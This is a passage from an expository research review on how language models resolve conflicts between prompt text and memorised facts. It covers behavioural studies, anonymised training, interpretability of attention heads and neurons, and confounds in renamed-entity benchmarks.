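The models couldn't fully ignore either the passage or their memory. GPT-5.2 lost 55.5 points when it should have ignored a plausible passage, and about 31 points when it should have accepted an implausible one. When the passage also explained why its contradicting answer was right, Qwen's score rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on tasks where it should have used the passage, and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on tasks where it should have used its memory.

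GPT-5.2's 33.7% may differ so much from GPT-5.5's near-perfect resistance in the other study because both the models and the conflicts were different. Jeripity Venkata used a single false sentence and warned about errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from real sources, for questions with more than one defensible answer. For example, one question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. One passage mentions fishing, and the other mentions work in IT, medicine and trading. A model that switches from the first answer to the second has failed to follow the instruction, but it hasn't necessarily accepted a false claim.

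Sun and colleagues also report that the pattern held when they made the instruction weaker or stronger, but their figures for Mistral don't entirely support this. With a neutral instruction to use only the passage, Mistral scored 44.8% when the passage agreed with its stored answer and 57.5% when the passage plausibly contradicted that answer, the reverse of the order in the main results. Stronger wording didn't reliably improve scores. OLMo2-7B's average over all the tasks fell from 44.5% to 30.8% when the instruction began "You MUST strictly and exclusively use".

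In another task, the models saw one passage that agreed with their memory and one that contradicted it, and were supposed to report both answers. Scores with plausible contradictions ranged from 41 to 61%, but the scoring gave partial credit, so a reply with just one of the two correct answers scored 67%. For the four smaller models with complete published figures, only 0.2 to 1.3% of replies gave exactly the two correct answers, so these models evidently picked one answer instead of reporting the disagreement.

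Memory can also distort how these experiments are graded, because many researchers use a language model to grade free-text answers. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a response that correctly repeated a passage's advice to treat toothache with motor oil. They had instructed it not to check facts, but it marked the response wrong on the grounds that the advice was dangerous. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with a human less closely than two humans agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). A study that uses such a grader may undercount answers that are faithful to altered text.

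The form of a question can decide the result even without an explicit instruction. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked an ordinary question after a false sentence about a capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored answer. When they replaced the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or its equivalent for other countries, the model gave the stored answer 95% of the time. Both results may be reasonable, since "of course" suggests that the writer is stating something everyone knows.

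The same study found no consistent effect of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training lowered the share of stored answers by an average of 12.7 points in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In Mistral's Ministral-3 models, it raised the share by 20.9 points in the versions trained to follow instructions and lowered it by 5.0 points in those trained to reason. The researchers gave every model plain text without the usual chat formatting, so the assistants might behave differently in normal use.

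### Training on text without names

If memorised facts interfere with reading, developers could try to keep a model from learning them. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained models on text in which software had replaced names with numbered placeholders, such as "PERSON184". Each name kept its placeholder within a document but got a new one in the next, so a model could learn how sentences about people work without learning facts about any particular person. This extends the method of Hermann and colleagues, who hid names in a reading test, to all of a model's training.

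The software missed 10 to 13% of names, and the researchers deliberately left numbers and dates unchanged. For comparison, they trained matching models on the original text. All the models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters. When someone uses an anonymised model, software replaces the names in the prompt and restores them in the answer.

The anonymised models could recall almost nothing closed-book, as intended, but they did better than the ordinary ones when the prompt contained evidence. The next table shows results for a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models that answered using passages from a Wikipedia search. FEVER is a set of claims to check against evidence.

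| Test | Score: ordinary | Score: anonymised | Relative gain | Abstention: ordinary | Abstention: anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 26% | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 6% | 13% | 20% |

Cohen and colleagues report gains of 20 to 25%, which matches the results on the two question-answering sets but not on FEVER. They attribute the improvement to greater reliance on evidence. The placeholders may also make the task easier, because a model can copy one placeholder from the passage instead of writing out a name. The researchers report that the trends held when they varied how they anonymised prompts, so the easier task probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

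These tests used ordinary retrieved passages, which were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant, rather than passages altered to contradict known facts. A model without memorised facts should have little trouble following altered text, but for the same reason it could seldom notice that a document was wrong.

### When following the text is right

If a user asks what a contract states, wants a summary of an article or sets up a fictional premise, the model should answer from the text, whether or not the text is true. If a user wants to know whether a claim is true, the text is only evidence, and the best answer depends on how reliable the text is compared with the model's memory.

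A simple calculation shows how the balance changes. Suppose the text is right with probability *t* and memory with probability *m*, and that their errors are independent. If the two disagree, at most one of them is right, and the odds in favour of the text are:

*t*(1 − *m*) : *m*(1 − *t*)

A fairly reliable source might have *t* = 0.95. If the question is about the director of an obscure film and *m* = 0.6, the odds are 0.38 to 0.03, or about 13 to 1 for the text. If the question is about the capital of France and *m* = 0.999, the odds are about 53 to 1 against the text. For a current officeholder, a model trained some time ago might have *m* = 0.5, which makes the odds 19 to 1 for the text.

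By this standard, a model should resist altered text about famous, stable facts and accept most corrections about obscure or changing ones. Current models do resist altered text more when the fact is famous, but not nearly enough when they see only a single false sentence. If the *DYNAMICQA* result holds for newer models, they are less likely to accept corrections about changing facts than about stable ones, when they should be more likely to. Agreement between independent sources is a good reason to trust a claim, but repeating a sentence or changing the order of the passages adds no evidence.

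Accepting text too readily is also a security risk. Xie and colleagues warn that a malicious outside tool could feed a model false information, and suggest checking what tools return before the model sees it. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified claims against their own knowledge, though he hasn't tested this against deliberate attacks. That instruction would also make a model more likely to reject true news. When reliable sources disagree, the model can give both answers and cite a source for each, so the user can judge.

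Augenstein reports that real search results rarely contradict a model's memory, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject the text they receive.

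## What happens inside a model when text and memory disagree

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred from a model's answers whether it had used the text or its memory. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the computation that leads to the answer and change parts of it.

A model splits its prompt into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. Its layers update these numbers in turn, and the final numbers for the last token determine what the model writes next. Two kinds of component make most of these updates. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, for example from "Poland" to the end of a question about its capital. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately, and earlier research suggests that models store many of their facts there.

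Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can also switch off a component, or strengthen or weaken it, and run the model again. If the answer changes, the component affects it, although the intervention may also have disturbed other things. Attention masking stops chosen tokens from receiving information from part of the prompt.

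### One head and the capital of Poland

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models in a prompt that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries and territories with each other's capitals. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

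The main results are for Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each. The researchers measured how much each of the 384 heads directly raised the score of "Warsaw" compared with "London", using 200 examples. They picked out a memory head, which pushed towards the real capital, and an in-context head, which pushed towards the false one. They then multiplied a head's contribution by a constant to strengthen, weaken or reverse it.

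Pythia originally gave the false capital for 26% of the prompts and the real one for 43%. When the researchers reversed the memory head, it gave the false capital for 86.2% and the real one for 4%, which cut the memorization ratio from 62% to 4%. The other changes had much smaller effects. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of real capitals only to 50%, and strengthening the in-context head raised the share of false ones by about 12 percentage points.

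The large effect involves more than a switch from memory to text. About a third of the gain came from prompts for which the model had originally given neither capital, often just repeating the country's name. Reversing the head also raised the number of answers that began by repeating the prompt's opening words, "The capital of [country] is", from 7,961 to 57,440. Of those 57,440 answers, 92% gave the false capital. The reversal may therefore have made the model repeat the first sentence word for word. Yu and colleagues suggest something similar but did not test it.

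The memory head also seems to be specific to geography. Its weights mainly promote words such as "Italy" and "Naples". When the researchers made the same change on CounterFact, a set of more varied facts, answers from the text and from memory both became rarer, and more answers matched neither. The experiment shows that this head contributes to recalling capitals, but not that it generally controls whether the model answers from the text or from memory.

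Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layers where the preference appears in their 31 models. This method converts the activations after each layer into word predictions, as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the scores of the real and false capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Both of the Pythia-1.4B heads are in that half.

### Heads that switch sides

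*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes memory heads and context heads in the later layers of models, and a way to resolve conflicts by removing one group. Li, Chen and Tong dispute that heads have such fixed roles in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). They built ParaConflict, which tests six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and company founders. The model has to complete each fact with no conflicting text, after one false sentence, or after a fluent paragraph supporting the false answer.

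The experiment on capitals used Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The table shows how much switching off each of four influential attention heads changed the probability of the two answers, in percentage points.

| Head | False answer, after one false sentence | False answer, after a false paragraph | Real answer, after one false sentence | Real answer, after a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
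| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

After one false sentence, removing any of these heads made the false answer more likely. After a false paragraph, removing either of the last two made it less likely. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the false answer would normally count as a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

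Changes that help separately can also work against each other. After a false paragraph, the model gave the real capital a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues explain that what a head does depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so changing one head can change what later heads do.

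They show how this can happen in a toy model with two layers of one head each. The first head marks each word with the word before it. The second head can use these marks to find an earlier copy of the last word and repeat whatever followed it. It can also find the subject of the prompt and produce a fact stored about it. Two constants, *C*₁ and *C*₂, set how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject. Two more, *C*₃ and *C*₄, set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the stored fact. The model gives the stored fact if

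exp(*C*₁) × *C*₃ < exp(*C*₂) × *C*₄

and copies from the text otherwise. Suppose that the model copies, and a researcher removes both heads because both took part in the copying. This fails to bring back the stored fact, because without the first head the second would have stopped copying and started recalling.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by running the model twice. They record the outputs of a few selected heads in a normal run, then add scaled copies of these outputs in a second run. The next table gives the percentage of real answers from Gemma-2B, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

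| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Removing heads (2024 method) | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Changing heads in a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Changing heads in a second run | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

A stored fact evidently remains accessible after the model reads a false paragraph. The unchanged model almost never gave the real answer after such a paragraph, but with a few attention heads changed, it did so nearly as often as when there was no conflict. The same method can also make a model follow the text more, and it raised Gemma's average on five tests of this from 45.0% to 66.2%. However, the researchers selected the heads because changing them produced the desired answer, so these results show how to steer a model but not how an unchanged model arrives at its answer.

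### Predicting the source before the answer

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, tested whether a model's activations reveal if it is about to answer from memory or from the prompt. They used four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and about 5,300 combinations of a subject and a relation, such as Bill Gates and the company he founded. One prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple and then repeated the sentence without its last word. They balanced the data so that half of the answers came from each source and a random guess would be right 50% of the time.

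The best probe was right 87% of the time. It used activations from layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the end of the repeated phrase, just before the answer. The researchers always tested the probes on kinds of fact left out of their training, so the probes can't have relied on the topic. As a control, they probed the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false claim, and accuracy fell to about 50%. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) also reports signs in Llama-3-8B's activations of which source the model will use.

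The probes may have been partly detecting how famous the subject was. Subjects for which the models answered from memory were more common in the training data. The control doesn't rule this out, because the first token of a name often doesn't identify the subject. Tighidet and colleagues describe the result only as a correlation.

A signal that a probe can read may have little effect on the model's answer. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) varied how firmly a prompt made a false claim. Qwen2.5-7B followed the text 90% of the time when the text stated that the grass was "definitely" purple, and 14% when it called this an unverified rumour. The researchers found a pattern in the activations that distinguished firm from doubtful wording. They then swapped the strength of this pattern between matching prompts, so each received a value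 that had occurred naturally in the other.

Shih and colleagues report that the swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model, while random patterns had almost no effect. But they add the effects of swapping in both directions, so a complete reversal would count as 200%. On average, each swap therefore moved the model's choices by only 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap. The pattern influences the choice, but much of the wording's effect on the answer must arise in other ways.

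In a further test, the pattern taken from questions about countries still distinguished firm from doubtful wording almost perfectly when applied to questions about states, and vice versa. But changing the pattern in any one layer shifted the model's choices by less than 4 percentage points, while changing the wording shifted them by 45 to 49 points.

### Neurons that restrain copying

In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues studied entropy neurons, a small group of neurons in the last MLP layer. They affect how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, but have little effect on how those words rank. In Microsoft's Phi-1.5, the group is 12 of 8,192 neurons.

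The researchers fixed each neuron at its average value, gave five models false statements to complete as before, and counted how often the source of the answer changed. They did the same with 100 random sets of neurons for comparison. The last four columns of the table show what share of the answers that had originally matched neither source, or had come from memory, switched to the text.

| Model | All answers that changed source (%) | Neither to text: entropy neurons (%) | Neither to text: random neurons (%) | Memory to text: entropy neurons (%) | Memory to text: random neurons (%) |
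|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

In four of the five models, holding the neurons' activity constant made copying from the text more common in cases where the model had given neither the memorised answer nor the text's answer. This supports the claim that the neurons restrain copying. It is much less clear that they do so in favour of memory, as Tighidet and colleagues propose, because in three models fewer answers switched from memory to text than when the same was done to random neurons.

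The effects are also tiny, with at least 99% of answers keeping the same source. They vary with the value at which the researchers fixed the neurons. In Llama-3-8B, between 0.1% and 99.5% of answers changed source, depending on that value. An extreme value probably disrupts the model in ways largely unrelated to the neurons' usual role.

### When the subject is a picture

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) tested seven models that accept images. They gave each model a false text, such as a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They started with 37,970 pairs, each matching a celebrity, building or artwork with a false claim about it. For each model, they kept only the pairs where it recognised the picture and knew the fact, which left about 1,000 to 2,600. The table shows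 how often the models gave the stored answer for two kinds of fact.

| Model | Artist: subject named (%) | Artist: subject pictured (%) | Building's country: subject named (%) | Building's country: subject pictured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.6 | 37.4 | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 25.9 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 98.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37.4 | 84.7 | 91.1 | 98.3 |
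| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0 | 52.2 | 21.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24.2 | 63.6 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.5 | 24.5 | 35.2 | 55.5 |

All the models except Gemma-3-27B relied more on memory when they saw a picture. For some other facts, such as celebrities' birth years, the picture made little or no difference.

To find out why, the researchers made three changes to the smallest model of each family:

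1. They switched off five neighbouring MLP layers at a time for the tokens of the name or picture. With pictures, this moved the models strongly towards the answer in the text. With names, it made much less difference.
2. They masked attention so that the name or picture could not receive information from the false text. With names, the models moved towards the stored answer, but most of this shift disappeared when the researchers restored the MLP layers' normal output. With pictures, masking had only a small effect.
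3. They took the activations for a picture from a late layer, in a run without the false text, and inserted them into the first layer. The models then gave the stored answer much less often, and nearly as rarely as with names.

Paraselli and colleagues conclude that a model identifies a named subject early enough to connect it with the false text, which stops the MLP layers from retrieving the stored fact. Identifying a subject from a picture takes more layers, and by then the retrieval has already happened. The best evidence for this comes from masking and restoring the MLP output, because it tests each step of the explanation separately. The results for Gemma-3-27B also fit, since its behaviour showed no such gap between names and pictures, and masking moved its answers towards memory with both.

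The explanation also predicts the results when the false text refers to its subject with a picture. The models gave the stored answer less often than before when the question showed the same picture, and more often when it used the subject's name. The drop was smaller when the question showed a different picture of the same subject, so it seems to depend on close similarity between the pictures. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help, and the gap between pictures and names remained at 16 to 31 percentage points in the three models.

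### Why renamed text is harder

In all of these experiments, two known answers conflict, so researchers can check whether a component favours Warsaw or London. A renamed passage has no stored answer that conflicts with the text. The models in *MemoReason* still lost accuracy on such passages and rarely gave the real-world answer. Tighidet and colleagues state that their results don't identify the mechanism.

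A possible cause is a signal for unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found some activation patterns in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models that respond to known players, films, songs and cities, and others that respond to unknown ones. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the smallest Gemma model, it refused to answer almost every question and declined to answer about a famous basketball player. The pattern also reduced attention from later heads to the name when they retrieved facts about it.

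An invented name might trigger the same pattern and make a model attend less to the name in the passage as well. Nobody seems to have tested this. One reason for doubt is that the heads Ferrando and colleagues studied retrieve stored facts, while other heads may collect facts from a text. The idea also fits poorly with SynthWorlds, where models did better with invented names once they had all the pages they needed. Researchers could test it by weakening the "unknown" pattern while a model reads renamed passages and checking whether its accuracy rises.

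Memory could also help a model choose the right answer on real passages when it gives two answers similar probabilities, as in the earlier example of 12 and 14 years. Researchers could test this by switching off memory heads while a model reads real passages. If memory does help in this way, accuracy should fall towards the score on renamed passages. But researchers would first have to find heads that keep the same role from one passage to the next, and the ParaConflict results suggest this will be difficult.

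## What the designs share, where they disagree and what can mislead them

All these experiments give a model text that no longer matches the facts it has memorised, then measure how its answers change. They differ in how much of the text they replace, and in whether the memorised facts then lead to a wrong answer or to none.

Unfamiliar names and spellings may also make a text harder to process, regardless of what the model has memorised. Two further studies help to estimate this effect. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, changed the names in ordinary reading tests. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, respelled whole languages in linguistics puzzles. The table includes both studies alongside the earlier experiments.

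| Study | What is replaced | Real twin? | Memory | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | The answer in a passage | Yes | Contradicted | Memorization ratio | 27.1% on new questions with familiar answers, 1.5% with new answers |
| Yan and colleagues | The name that answers the question | Yes | Mostly contradicted | Exact match | Small drops on three tests, large ones on two |
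| Xie and colleagues | The model's own answer, in a new passage | No | Contradicted | Memorization ratio | 2–16% with opposing evidence only, 43–65% with one passage on each side |
| Basmov and colleagues | The subject or the answer of a sentence | Yes | Absent or contradicted | F1 | Near-perfect on plain renamed sentences, poor on "might" |
| Wu and colleagues (CofCA) | Names and other key terms | No, different questions | Absent | F1 and similar scores | Lower scores, for unclear reasons |
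| Glockner and colleagues | Whole news stories | No | Absent | Accuracy, including abstention | Models often answer when a fact is missing |
| Gong and colleagues | A whole population | No | Absent | F1 | Scores fall as questions need more steps |
| Gu and colleagues | Names and dates | Yes | Absent | Knowledge advantage gap | 16 to 21 points closed-book, −2 to −10 with all needed pages |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Names, dates and other numbers | Yes | Absent | Knowledge advantage gap and shortcut rate | Gap of 1 to 5 points, shortcut rate of 1 to 3% |
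| Khouja and colleagues | The spelling of a language | Yes | Absent | Exact match | Best scores fall from about 59% to 48% |

The numbers in the last column can't be compared across rows. A memorization ratio of 27% measures how often a model gave the memorized answer rather than the one in the text, while a gap of 5 points measures how many more questions it got right.

### Easier in SynthWorlds, harder in MemoReason

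Gu and colleagues found that models given all the text they needed scored 2 to 10 points higher with invented names, whereas Tighidet and colleagues found that they scored 1 to 5 points lower. The choice of models can't explain this difference, because two models appear in both studies. The table gives the gaps for these two models, and a negative number means that the model scored higher on renamed text.

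| Model | SynthWorlds, all needed pages | MemoReason, all questions | MemoReason, extractive questions with variant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | −10.3 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −9.2 | 3.4 | 7.8 |

The last column most closely matches SynthWorlds, whose questions also ask for names and dates stated in the pages but require several such facts.

The reversal in SynthWorlds is larger than it looks, because memory should have helped with the real names. In the simple model of reading and recall, the expected advantage is (1 − *r*)*k*, where *r* is the renamed score and *k* is the real closed-book score. This is between 2 and 4 points for the four models. Something must have cancelled that advantage and lowered the real scores further, for a total effect of roughly 4 points in GPT-5-mini and 14 in gpt-oss-20b.

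How much a model knows doesn't seem to determine the size of the reversal. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b both scored 21.6 closed-book on the real questions, but their gaps when given all the pages were −2.0 and −9.2.

The differences between the studies described below could explain the disagreement. These explanations are all hypotheses, but most would be easy to test because both sets of materials are public.

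In both studies, models did worse on the version that the researchers had made by converting the other, possibly because the conversion left awkward wording. Gu and colleagues had a model write the articles and questions with invented names and then put the real names in, so any awkwardness ended up in the real version. One real question, for example, contains the invented-looking place name "Arathon". Tighidet and colleagues started from real passages, so the awkwardness ended up in the renamed ones, where a "Stability Council" is a system of government. But Gu and colleagues discarded pairs whose wording had changed much, and a few leftover names seem unlikely to explain a 14-point gap. Researchers could test this explanation by making pairs in both directions from the same facts.

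Another possibility is that familiar wording helped models in MemoReason. Most of its real passages are introductions to Wikipedia articles, which models have probably seen word for word many times in training. In SynthWorlds, the sentences are new in both versions. Paraphrasing the MemoReason passages, with the same changes to the real and renamed versions, would test this. If the wording matters, the gap should shrink.

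The real pages in SynthWorlds may also clash with what models have learned, because they come from Wikidata, which is incomplete and sometimes out of date. For example, the page about the novelist Robert Silverberg describes him as still living in Brooklyn, although he moved to California in the 1970s. A well-informed model would have reason to reject the expected answer to a question about his home. Gu and colleagues make a broader version of this argument, that memory distracts models from the text. To test it, researchers could ask each model for the relevant facts closed-book and sort the questions by whether its answers agree with the pages. The reversal should be largest for the questions where they disagree.

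The prompts could make such clashes matter more in SynthWorlds. MemoReason's prompt forbids outside knowledge. The SynthWorlds prompt includes instructions to analyse the passages, reason and give a single name or date, but none to ignore prior knowledge. Instructions of this kind had large effects in studies of altered text, so an obvious experiment is to run each benchmark with the other's prompt.

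Scoring by overlapping words may also contribute to the reversal, because it penalises a correct answer that uses another of a real entity's names. If each such answer loses two-thirds of its credit, about 21% of gpt-oss-20b's answers would have to use another name to account for the full 14 points. That seems high for a model that has just read the expected name. For GPT-5-mini, 6% would be enough. Researchers could check this in two ways without running the models again. They could rescore the answers, accepting the alternative names listed in Wikidata, and they could calculate the gap only for questions whose answer is a date. Dates have no aliases, so a reversal among those questions would need another explanation.

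Finally, SynthWorlds supplied irrelevant pages along with the needed ones, while MemoReason supplied a single passage. Irrelevant pages about real people might lead a model to recall facts that seem relevant to the question. Invented names might also be easier to tell apart than real ones, since several kings, for example, are called William. Removing the irrelevant pages would test both ideas.

The clash with memory, made worse by the prompt, seems the best explanation for the SynthWorlds result, since it could explain why models with equal knowledge differ so much. But the two studies' results may also have separate causes: familiar text could help models in general, while SynthWorlds's prompt and scoring hide the benefit. The clearest test would start with the two gpt-oss models on SynthWorlds and adopt MemoReason's prompt, scoring and single-passage format one at a time, to see which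 change reverses the sign of the gap.

### What an unfamiliar name costs

Yan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of losing knowledge about an entity from the effect of giving it a strange name. When the answer to a question was the name of a person, organisation or place, they replaced it throughout the passage. The new names came from other answers in the same test, public databases of real names, or random letters. In one example, the three replacements for a person's name were Michael, Ashvith and "Uqlcs", in that order.

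The models were BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, which predate today's chatbots and can only mark a stretch of the passage as the answer. The table gives BERT's percentage of exact answers.

| Test | Original names | Names from the same test | Names from databases | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
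| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

On TriviaQA, BERT lost 14.4 points when the new names came from the same test, another 8.6 when they came from databases, and 25 more when they were random letters. More than two-thirds of the total loss therefore came from changing the kind of replacement name. Yan and colleagues attribute the first loss to missing knowledge and the later ones to names that look unlike those the model was fine-tuned on.

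But part of the first loss may come from a conflict between the passage and memorised facts. If a question asks who wrote a certain book and the passage now names someone else, the text has been altered as in the 2021 substitution study. These readers can only give answers that appear in the passage, but memorised facts about the book could still make them less likely to choose the new name.

In the three tests where renaming caused small losses, people had marked the answers in the passages. In SearchQA and TriviaQA, software matched questions with web text containing the right answer, whether or not the text gave enough evidence for it. Yan and colleagues suggest that readers trained on such pairs learn to rely on associations with names, because careful reading often isn't enough to find the answer. The quality of the training data therefore affected how much renaming hurt performance.

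The way a model was pretrained also affected the results. On TriviaQA, RoBERTa and SpanBERT each lost about 11 points when the new names came from the same test. Replacing those names with random letters lowered RoBERTa's score by another 32 points but SpanBERT's by only 16. SpanBERT had learned to fill in whole missing phrases, which probably made it better at handling unfamiliar ones. Larger versions of the models were affected at least as much as smaller ones.

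The effect of renaming also depended on the type and origin of the name. Substituting names from a database lowered BERT's TriviaQA score by 36.3 points for places, 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. BERT scored 54.6% with American personal names and 44.8% with Chinese ones, while SpanBERT's scores differed by only 3.9 points. How common an American first name was, or how clearly it was male or female, made no detectable difference.

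These losses would be much smaller in current models, which read invented names well in SynthWorlds. They still show that it is risky to draw a general conclusion from a single style of invented name. An experiment could measure how much of its gap depends on the style by using pronounceable names, real but obscure names and random letters.

Strange names may also be harder for models because they split into more tokens than common ones. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) tested ChatGPT on relationships whose names were strings of four to eight random letters, such as "yufevh" for "friend of". ChatGPT did worse with these than with short codes such as "r1". But it also had trouble with meaningless single-token labels, which it often treated as typing errors, so splitting is probably not the only problem.

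### Changed rules and changed spelling

Some researchers have changed the rules of a task instead of the facts in a text. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues gave models variants of 11 tasks, including arithmetic in unusual number bases. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where each column carries over at nine instead of ten. The models could often handle the variants to some extent, but did consistently worse than under the usual rules.

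This resembles altered text more than renamed text, because a practised method gives the wrong answer. The variants may be harder for anyone who has mostly practised the usual version, so a lower score doesn't show that a model merely recites memorised solutions. The researchers also asked simple questions about the new rules to check that the models had understood them. Renamed reading tests could include a similar check, for instance by asking whether "Kytarathia" is a country before asking a question that depends on knowing this.

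Khouja and colleagues changed the form of 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students, while keeping their rules. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate something new. A model that already knows the language can answer without working out the grammar, as GPT-4o did when it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without the puzzle's examples.

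To prevent this, the researchers replaced each language's letters according to rules that experts had written for that puzzle, because a random replacement could have made some puzzles unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after a word whose last vowel is e or i, and -suz after one whose last vowel is o or u. Two other pairs of vowels each have their own form. The replacement had to keep each pair together but could swap one pair for another. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved the puzzles. Each puzzle had up to six respelled versions.

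Respelling lowered the best score from about 59% to 48%, which was achieved by GPT-5, a model from 2025. Several results suggest that lost knowledge of the languages explains much of the drop. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the respelled ones. On the harder puzzles, the drop was larger for languages with more speakers, which models have probably seen more of in training. For the Japanese and Finnish puzzles, the drop averaged 59 points across all models. If strange spelling were the whole problem, the number of speakers should make little difference.

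The drop was also similar on five puzzles that had not yet appeared online. The models couldn't have memorised those answers, so knowledge of the language must have helped them, unless the strange spelling caused the drop.

To estimate how much respelling alone lowers scores, the researchers gave 172 people either the original or a respelled version of one of six fairly easy puzzles. People scored 5.7 points lower on the respelled versions. On the same puzzles, the average model lost 8.6 points, and models trained to reason at length lost 5.8. If the participants didn't know the languages, the strange spelling could explain the reasoning models' entire loss on these puzzles.

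That comparison is imprecise. If the standard deviation were 30 points, which is a plausible guess, the margin of error with about 86 people in each group would be about 9 points either way. Easy puzzles also require less knowledge of the language, so the result may not apply to harder ones. Still, none of the other paired experiments described here has a comparable human baseline, and without one we can only guess how much unfamiliar form lowers scores.

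The researchers also tested whether the way text splits into tokens could explain the drop. They made Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, process the letters separately, either by putting dashes between them or by giving each letter its own token. The table gives the percentage of exact answers.

| Puzzle | Usual tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
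| Respelled | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Separating the letters didn't improve scores, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that the failures probably have some other cause. But the results on the original puzzles allow a different reading. Splitting familiar words into letters lowered this model's score to 5.1%, almost exactly its score on respelled puzzles with the usual tokens. Letters may be harder to process, or the model may no longer have recognised words it knew. All scores were below 9%, which is too low to tell these causes apart. A better test would use a stronger model and include an invented language, whose words the model couldn't already know.

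### Confounds and how to check for them

The table lists the main ways a comparison between real and renamed text can mislead. "Inflates" means the problem makes the gap look larger than the real effect of losing memorised facts, and "hides" means it makes the gap look smaller.

| Problem | How it works | Effect on the gap | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Dates or relationships identify the real subject | Usually hides it | Ask the strongest available model to name the subject |
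| More tokens | A rare name splits into pieces that are harder to track or copy | Inflates it | Match the token counts of old and new names |
| Lost cues | The new name no longer suggests a gender, region or type of thing | Inflates it | State the cue in both versions |
| Broken coherence | Some of the remaining text fits only the original | Inflates it | Have people who don't know the subject answer both versions |
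| Unequal difficulty | The versions have different questions, or one has harder sums | Either | Use the same questions and several renamed copies |
| Abstention | Strange content makes a model decline to answer | Inflates it | Count abstentions separately from wrong answers |
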